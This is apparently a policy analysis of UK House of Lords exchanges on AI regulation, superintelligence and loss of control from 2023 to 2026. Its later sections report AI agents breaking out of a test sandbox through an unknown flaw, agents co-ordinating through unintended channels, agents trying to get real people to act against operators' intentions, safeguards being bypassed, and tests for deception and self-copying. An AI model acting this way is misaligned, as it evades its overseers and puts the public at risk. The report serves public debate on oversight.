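Holmes raised the subject again in a question for short debate, asking what the government thought of the case for a cross-sector AI bill (full text in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Most of the peers who spoke wanted more law but disagreed on what kind. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short Act telling existing regulators to apply shared principles, which was close to what Camrose had expected to need eventually. Lord Thomas, a former judge, preferred a single regulator. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make the AI Security Institute an independent body under its own Act, so that no future government could close it quickly. Baroness Harding thought a commission should come first, like the Warnock committee that studied human embryology in the 1980s.

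Others pressed for rules on developers. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked Lloyd why the government had dropped the commitment it made in the 2024 King's Speech in favour of regulation at the point of use. He argued that some of the gravest risks arise before anyone uses a model. His example was Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Its developer, Anthropic, had withheld it from the public, but another company might not be so careful. Lord Young of Acton drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. Anthropic had submitted it to the institute for testing, which he took as proof that companies had commercial reasons to put safety first. He also feared that regulation would favour large firms that could afford compliance departments. Anthropic's voluntary decision worked in this case, but Young's argument depends on every other developer making the same choice.

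Baroness Alexander, also Labour, asked when the consultation would start and whether ministers would require high-risk systems to be tested before release. Clement-Jones called the policy "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, opposed a single regulator but also complained, "I do not know what this Government's approach is".

In her reply, Lloyd said that the government had written to 19 regulators in January, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. The Conservatives had sent similar letters in February 2024, but Camrose had said those covered risks as well as opportunities. Lloyd said the regulating for growth bill would let businesses test new products in sandboxes across the economy. She later said that many laws assumed a human would always be driving a vehicle or crewing a ship, and might need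 to change. Clement-Jones had warned that, according to the government's briefing notes, laws could be permanently set aside after successful trials. He feared that ministers would gain the power to do this without a new Act.

On the most powerful models, Lloyd pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models. Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. She gave no date for a consultation and did not say whether testing would become compulsory.

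As she finished, Harper pointed out that seven minutes remained. He said he had "not heard the Government explain why they have changed their approach" and invited her to use the time to do so. Lloyd answered that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors, including the risks to consumers and the state of competition, so the government regulated AI at the point of use. She added that laws such as the Online Safety Act and the GDPR already covered some uses of AI.

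This restated the policy without explaining the change. Lloyd's reasons for trusting sector regulators were sensible, but they had been just as true when Labour made its promise in 2024. Vallance had also given them in June and July 2025, while he was still planning a law. And they had little to do with the companies the promise covered. A financial regulator may know a lot about how banks use a model but have no say over how the developer trains or tests it.

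Harper had made the question easier for Lloyd by describing the original commitment as one to legislate "for a cross-sector approach", which was closer to Vallance's remarks of July 2025 than to the manifesto. This allowed her to respond by comparing sector regulators with a cross-sector law, without addressing the developers. Watson had asked the question more precisely half an hour earlier, and she did not answer him either.

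The most likely explanation is that ministers came to see an AI law as a threat to growth. Alexander suggested this in the debate, and it would explain both the growth lab consultation and the new bill. Lloyd could have defended that choice openly, since several Conservatives in the room shared the concern, but doing so would have meant admitting the government had changed its mind.

Holmes then asked what happened in fields with no competent regulator, and how citizens could expect consistent treatment as they met AI in health, tax and education. Lloyd answered only the second question. She said consistency was not always the most important principle, because regulators had different duties, such as protecting consumers or cutting carbon emissions. This is a reasonable defence of letting regulators differ, but it does not address problems that fall outside every regulator's remit.

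### The last answers before DSIT closed

Peers asked again about regulating AI on 16 July 2026, four days before Burnham became prime minister. The opening questioner pointed out that the AI Security Institute could not make companies work with it, and asked when regulation would come. According to UK Parliament, the minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to", and had done so in the Online Safety Act. A viscount asked whether regulators could cope with their growing workload and whether the incoming prime minister supported the approach. The minister described the help regulators would get but said nothing about the prime minister. When Holmes asked whether an AI bill would bring clarity and consistency, she said the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to".

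By this point Labour was offering peers less than Camrose had. He had told them that every country would need to legislate on the most capable systems once the risks were better understood, and that he expected to put a legal duty on regulators. The July answer committed the government to neither such a law nor such a duty.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined how this patchwork of regulators was working. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that the law was "patchy and confused", that no single body co-ordinated regulation, and that people harmed by AI sometimes could not get redress. It also found that large developers had too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations that used their systems, even though those organisations were often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. Baroness Fraser had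 raised a similar concern with Camrose in November 2023, when she asked whether everyone involved would assume that safety was someone else's responsibility. He called liability "a deeply complex issue" and said the new institute was looking into it.

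## What ministers told peers about losing control of advanced AI

Some of the peers who wanted an AI law worried more about people losing control of AI than about recruitment software. The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, described two ways this could happen. People might stop supervising AI properly because it worked too fast to follow or because competition pushed them to automate too much. Or a system might actively undermine its supervisors, perhaps because its goals differed from what its developers intended. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks.

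### Camrose and the Bletchley summit

On 26 June 2023 Lord Reid, a former Labour home secretary, told Camrose that AI would soon be cleverer than people but would lack empathy, and would achieve its ends by any means. "Opinions vary but the risk is there", Camrose replied (Hansard, 2023). He added that Reid's scenario would become reality if countries did not take due account of the risks. He wanted countries to share a safety regime. Lord Harries suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Camrose said he would not exclude China from the talks, but he did not take up the idea of an agency.

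On 24 July 2023 peers debated advanced AI, its risks and how to regulate it, on a motion from Lord Ravensdale (House of Lords Library, 2023). Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, said the subject arguably "trumps all others in the world in importance" (Hansard, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). In his closing speech, Camrose counted "super-intelligence putting humanity in danger" among the risks that were hard to measure (Hansard, 2023). He said a new central team would monitor existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He also pointed to a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models and to the safety summit that Britain would host that autumn.

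On 24 October, a week before the summit, Camrose told peers that it was too soon to regulate. Jones, then in opposition, asked why the government was not seeking something more robust than voluntary guidelines for technology companies. Camrose said the companies' existing voluntary agreement with the White House "needs to be codified to make it non-voluntary". He said the summit would discuss this (Hansard, 2023).

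At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight governments signed a non-binding declaration and leading companies made voluntary promises on testing. The government's statement to peers a week later, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed loss of control among the dangers that participants found particularly pressing. The government also launched the AI Safety Institute. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the institute would test models, do safety research and share information with other countries, on about £65 million a year. No Chinese company had agreed to hand over its models.

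In May 2024 he said in a written answer, published by UK Parliament, that the institute reported to the secretary of state and would publish its findings where commercial secrecy and national security allowed. Peers therefore relied on the department for much of what they could learn about the danger. The institute was a sensible response to how little was known, but it had no power to stop a developer from releasing a model, even if its tests revealed a serious problem.

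### The MI5 warning and Lord Leong's answers

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that ignoring the potential for harm would be reckless. Fairfax made the warning the subject of a debate on 8 January 2026, with help from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. He asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and to champion an international ban.

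In the debate (Hansard, 2026), peers explained why they doubted that developers could keep control of their AI systems. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that companies grow modern AI systems rather than assembling them piece by piece, so even the developers do not understand them. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, quoted the head of Anthropic as saying that people understood "maybe" 3% of how such systems worked. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party, however, doubted that language models alone would ever reach human-level intelligence. Kidron worried about a slower loss of control, in which the British state came to depend on American systems that it could not inspect or stop using.

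Camrose, speaking for the opposition, called for an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), better-coordinated international standards, and work on what it would mean in practice to keep AI in line with human goals. He warned that some countries and organisations had stronger incentives to move fast than to be safe, but he did not ask for a ban.

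Leong, replying for the government, said that some experts expected AGI by 2030. He said the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that its alignment project would fund up to £15 million of research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He neither accepted nor rejected Fairfax's three requests. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating AI at the point of use gave developers "a free pass". Leong asked in return whether the government should regulate the infrastructure, the data or the models, and said ministers were still working out what was best. His answer was candid, but it came 18 months after Labour had promised rules for the most powerful models.

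Leong gave a weaker answer on 22 January, when Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked what specific mechanisms the government was setting up to keep meaningful human control over increasingly autonomous systems. Leong named no mechanism. He said progress had never been free of risk, mentioned the Moon landing and Henry Ford, and moved on to £500 million of investment in British AI. In the same exchange, he told another peer that the institute would do "all the necessary tests to ensure safety" before products were released (Hansard, 2026). This overstated the institute's role, because it relied on voluntary testing.

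### Lloyd's answers of 26 January

In written answers in November and December 2025, Lloyd said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". On 26 January 2026 she began instead by saying that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could achieve it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, replied that the companies trying to build it "do not know the outcome" and that there were "currently no barriers to the development". He was right about British law, since no Act stops a company from trying to build superintelligence or requires it to show first that it could control the result.

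Lloyd agreed that working with other countries was critical, but otherwise relied on point-of-use regulation. That does not address Hunt's concern, because a developer could lose control of a system before anyone had put it to use. She was more forthcoming when Lord St John asked about jobs. She said the institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, with further growth "almost certain", and was tracking abilities that "would test the limits of human control". Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) also records that when Camrose asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together, she cited recent trade deals and an international network for testing AI.

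Baroness Harding repeated her 8 January request for a commission like Mary Warnock's on embryology. Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. The limit has lasted 40 years. Harding said the institute studied what AI could do, but somebody also had to decide what it should do. Lloyd replied that the institute worked with other researchers on the implications for society and published its findings. Lloyd did not answer her request for a commission.

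The Warnock example is good evidence that a country can agree on a limit before scientists can cross it. Hunt and Harding both argued that the settled rules later helped British research. The example is a weaker guide to enforcement, because Parliament could apply the 14-day rule to every laboratory in Britain, whereas most of the companies closest to superintelligence are American or Chinese.

### The moratorium debate

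On 29 January Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). He argued that each company felt compelled to speed up because its rivals were doing the same, so governments would have to agree on safeguards together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

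Hunt answered those who thought a treaty impossible by citing the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol did begin during the Cold War, but he was wrong to say that every country signed it within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009.

Several peers shared Hunt's fears but thought his proposed moratorium was impractical. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred Harding's commission and a consultation on requiring companies by law to open their models to testing. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but unachievable while Donald Trump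 was president.

Markham compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which North Korea had built even though they require enriched uranium and large plants that other countries can observe. He expected superintelligence to be easier to hide, and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop it first if the West restricted itself.

Goldsmith had given a partial answer to this three weeks earlier. The most advanced AI depends on chips that are made with a small supply of specialised machines and installed in enormous data centres, so governments have places to inspect. Markham was also arguing against a "one-sided moratorium", which Hunt had not proposed. But Hunt did not explain how inspectors would tell a forbidden project from a permitted one, and without a way to do that, no government could be confident that its rivals had stopped.

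Lloyd's reply did not mention the moratorium by name. She argued that:

- nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years, so policy should rest on evidence;
- the institute had tested more than 30 models and shared evidence of the most serious risks with security agencies;
- the alignment project was distributing its £15 million;
- Britain co-ordinated the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members included the United States and the EU;
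- being competitive in AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all".

Hunt wanted a halt because developers could not predict what they would produce, so uncertainty was a poor reply to him. The testing was useful, but it covered models that companies had already built and chosen to share. Alignment research might one day make a moratorium unnecessary, but it gave no reason to let development continue in the meantime. The funding for this research was also small compared with the £500 million that Lloyd said was going to British AI start-ups.

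The testing network came closer to an answer. Countries that wanted to limit dangerous capabilities would first need to agree on how to measure them, and the network already brought some of those countries together to do that. But the members Lloyd named did not include China, and countries that agreed on how to measure a capability would still be far from agreeing to limit it.

Of Lloyd's points, only the one about competitiveness was a reason to oppose a halt. If Britain stopped and others did not, it would lose its influence over the technology and still face the danger. That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but not against an agreement that binds everyone. If every government reasoned this way, the race Hunt described would continue. Lloyd did not use the better objection, that nobody could enforce a moratorium, although Tarassenko had put it to her and Camrose had used the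 same argument against banning deepfake software in 2023.

### Red lines and the limits of testing

On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with a significant effect on the economy and national security. Berger said that leading companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges and asked when regulation would come. Leong said the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully.

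Tarassenko again asked for a group of experts to study the approach to superintelligence. Leong replied that the institute already tested models against "clear red lines", including deception and copying themselves without help. He also said it had carried out more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months (Hansard, 2026). On 8 January he had given the same number for all the models it had tested so far. He did not say what would happen to a model that crossed a red line. Colville asked about copying a Californian rule that requires developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before release. In reply, Leong talked about skills training and small businesses.

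In an exchange on 16 June, published by UK Parliament, the minister said the institute had examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. A peer replied that the institute had found ways round their safeguards, including a possible way to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister said the government had advised British companies on protecting themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks.

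By then the US government had intervened, and the models were unavailable worldwide. One peer said Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off non-American users. The episode showed that a government with authority over a developer could act within hours, but British ministers had no comparable power. Withdrawing a model is also much easier than stopping research towards a better one.

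### AI agents and the Council of Europe convention

Peers also asked about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 23 February, when asked about businesses using them, Lloyd said that the more sensitive the tasks people delegated to AI, "the more thoughtful we must be". She pointed to an £11 million fund for companies that check whether AI products are trustworthy, according to UK Parliament. On 19 March, when asked about the cyber security of autonomous systems, she said that organisations "should use" the government's code of practice. Her answers offered businesses help and advice but no new obligations.

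Britain had signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in 2024. It had not ratified the convention, so it was not yet bound by it. In the moratorium debate, Lloyd had presented the convention as the world's first international agreement on AI. Clement-Jones asked Leong on 3 February when Britain would ratify it, and Leong listed the international bodies Britain worked with.

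He asked Lloyd the question on 23 June, quoting the government's statement that existing laws "will be enhanced" after ratification. She gave no date, but said the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and let countries choose how to apply it, including through sector regulators, according to UK Parliament. It is hard to see why ratification was taking so long if so little had to change. The convention would not have restricted the development of superintelligence in any case. When Lord Brooke, a Labour peer, said any international agreement would depend on China and a reluctant United States, Lloyd responded by talking about British investment.

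### What the government said after DSIT closed

The clearest ministerial account of loss of control came on 7 September, after DSIT was abolished. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement also made in the Lords, Narayan (2026) described incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents co-ordinated through unintended channels for several days. Some tried to get real people to take actions the operators had not intended.

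Narayan stressed that all this happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that good security and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented it. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. But he said there could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them.

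This answered Earl Russell's question more fully than Leong had in January, and it included actual measures. It also weakened the assurance peers had heard most often, because ministers had cited the institute's work whenever peers asked about control, and the institute had now failed to contain an agent during its own tests. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results, as a testing body should. But the case for relying on voluntary good practice looked weaker once the best-informed organisations in the field had failed to follow it.

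On 12 October Narayan returned to AI security in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The government's answers in the Lords had hardly changed since Lloyd's in January. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office when Goldsmith asked what talks the government was holding on international regulation of superintelligence. Wood acknowledged "serious risks", then cited point-of-use regulation, the institute's foreign partners and the testing network, according to UK Parliament. He did not mention any talks on regulation or a ban.

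Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world had reached a "tipping point" and frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone expected (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World at AI ‘Tipping Point’, UK PM Warns*, 2026). He read from a letter the AI Security Institute had just sent him, part of which appears in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It said it was "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

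The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

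In January, Lloyd had treated uncertainty about AI as a reason to gather more evidence, but Burnham treated it as a reason to seek an international agreement quickly, much as Camrose had in June 2023. Burnham was also taking up Hunt's 26 January request that Lloyd start talking to other countries about safety controls. Hunt's moratorium would have required companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Burnham's principle could lead to the same requirement, but it could also allow companies to continue as long as they said they were in control.
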